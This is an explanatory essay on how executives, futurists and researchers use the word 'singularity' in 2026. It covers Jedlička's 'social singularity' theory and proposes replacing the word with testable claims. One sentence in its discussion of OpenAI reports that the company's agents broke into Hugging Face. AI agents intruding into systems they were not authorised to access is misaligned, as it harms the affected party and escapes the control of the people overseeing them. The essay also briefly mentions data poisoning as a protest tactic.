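Elon Musk used the word at least twice on 22 November. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post that passes on a news report, describes both statements. One greeted a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's self-driving software, which Musk has a commercial interest in promoting. Safer driving software isn't a superhuman mind, and nobody would have trouble following the change. The other statement was a reply to a post by Liv Boeree: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome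 to the Singularity." *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) gives the same wording for the reply.

Altman says we are in the singularity, but other executives have described it differently. HotNews.ro's *Șeful OpenAI spune că am ajuns în „singularitatea”* reports that in May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia dismissed talk of it as speculative invention. None of these remarks came with a definition, so it is impossible to tell how much the three men disagree about AI itself. The same article explained the word with the plot of *The Terminator*, a decade after Eden's complaint.

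Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, still predicts human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. He told *The Guardian* that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, with tiny robots that enter the brain through its capillaries.

Kurzweil's emphasis, however, has moved further towards merging with machines. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him describing AI as a way for people to expand who they are and consider things that were impossible for them even a year ago. He advises Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, so he has an interest in this view. In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". If she is right, people who merge with machines to keep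 up may not survive the process.

Kahn's *Fortune* feature *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) is closer to Kurzweil's 2005 criterion. Its summary describes a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up.

Researchers at the same companies often choose more specific terms. Chan's co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote of an "intelligence explosion", and Anthropic titled its account of the subject *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues wrote about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Amodei rejected "the Singularity" by name. These examples suggest that technical writers prefer to name the process they mean, but they don't show that any laboratory has a policy on the word. The newer terms can also lose their meaning, as when Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived.

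### A break caused by expecting one

All these speakers assume that any break will come from the technology itself. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the expectation of a break could cause one first. He defines a "social singularity" as a discontinuity in society caused by the anticipated or imagined approach of the technological singularity. It occurs when people act as if the technological singularity were already happening or inevitable, and their actions become powerful enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. Protest or regulatory delay alone doesn't meet his definition.

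Jedlička starts from the sociological principle that people respond to what they believe about a situation. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Beliefs about AI could have similar effects once groups organise around them. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, in conflict with people who have lost work or independence to it. He cites hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters as early signs of organised resistance, but he doesn't think current protests are large enough to stop the spread of AI.

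One of the theories he cites explains how gradual changes in opinion could have a sudden result. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, nobody joins the first. An opinion poll might give no warning of a riot, because a tiny difference in one person's attitude can decide whether the whole crowd joins in.

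A social singularity could also prevent the technological one. If enough people believe that superhuman machines are coming, they might force governments to stop the research, and the forecast would be wrong because people believed it. They might also fail, and the machines might arrive anyway. Yudkowsky raised a related point in 2002, when he complained that Kurzweil treated the singularity as inevitable and left no room for people to influence it.

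OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is a test of this mechanism. In a September interview, later quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. He also said he got nervous when he heard rumours that people thought they had solved alignment (the problem of giving AI the right goals) well enough to continue training. Two months earlier he had declared that the singularity had begun, so he may have been acting on that belief.

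But this episode is weak evidence for Jedlička's mechanism. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a company can become more careful after an accident without expecting a singularity, as airlines do when they ground aircraft. An executive's statement is also too small a change to redirect AI by itself.

Investment may be a better example. AI companies are spending enormous sums even though most executives report no effect on productivity, and at least some of that spending makes sense only if investors expect much more capable machines. The money pays for computers that could make those machines possible. Jedlička allows for this kind of acceleration but writes much more about resistance.

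His theory is hard to test because he doesn't specify how large a response must be, and he accepts that decades of calm might precede a sudden upheaval. He presents it as a way to widen the range of scenarios, not as a complete predictive model, and it serves that purpose well. It also gives the perceptions of unmodified humans a larger role than Kurzweil did. If enough people think history is about to break, their reaction could cause a break that anyone can measure, even if the technology develops smoothly.

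### Replacing the word with a claim

Some writers keep the word and try to define it carefully. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* says that the word's many definitions cause confusion, then defines it as an unprecedented discontinuity in human history, triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people. But the same page begins by equating the singularity with artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine as intelligent as people, so it uses two different thresholds.

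The alternative is to state the claim directly. The dates in this table are only examples.

| What the speaker may mean | A specific claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving machines | AI progress will keep accelerating without more researchers or computers | Progress slows when companies stop adding them |
| Superhuman minds | By 2035, AI will do all office work better than the best people | People still do some of it better |
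| An economic break | World output will double within one year before 2050 | No such year occurs |
| Change too fast to follow | Companies will release AI systems faster than regulators can test them | Regulators keep up |

Speakers who make this replacement lose a short, famous word that can refer to several developments at once. Such a word is useful to anyone who believes that superhuman minds, rapid growth and an unpredictable future will arrive together. However, the three claims together can't be more likely than the least likely of them. If they were independent and each had a 60% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 22%. The claims are probably linked, so the real figure would be higher. Using one word for all of them makes it easy to forget that each needs its own evidence.

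The speaker can also be proved wrong. Nobody can show that Musk was mistaken to welcome us to the singularity, but anyone with the accident figures can check whether his cars have become 25 times safer.
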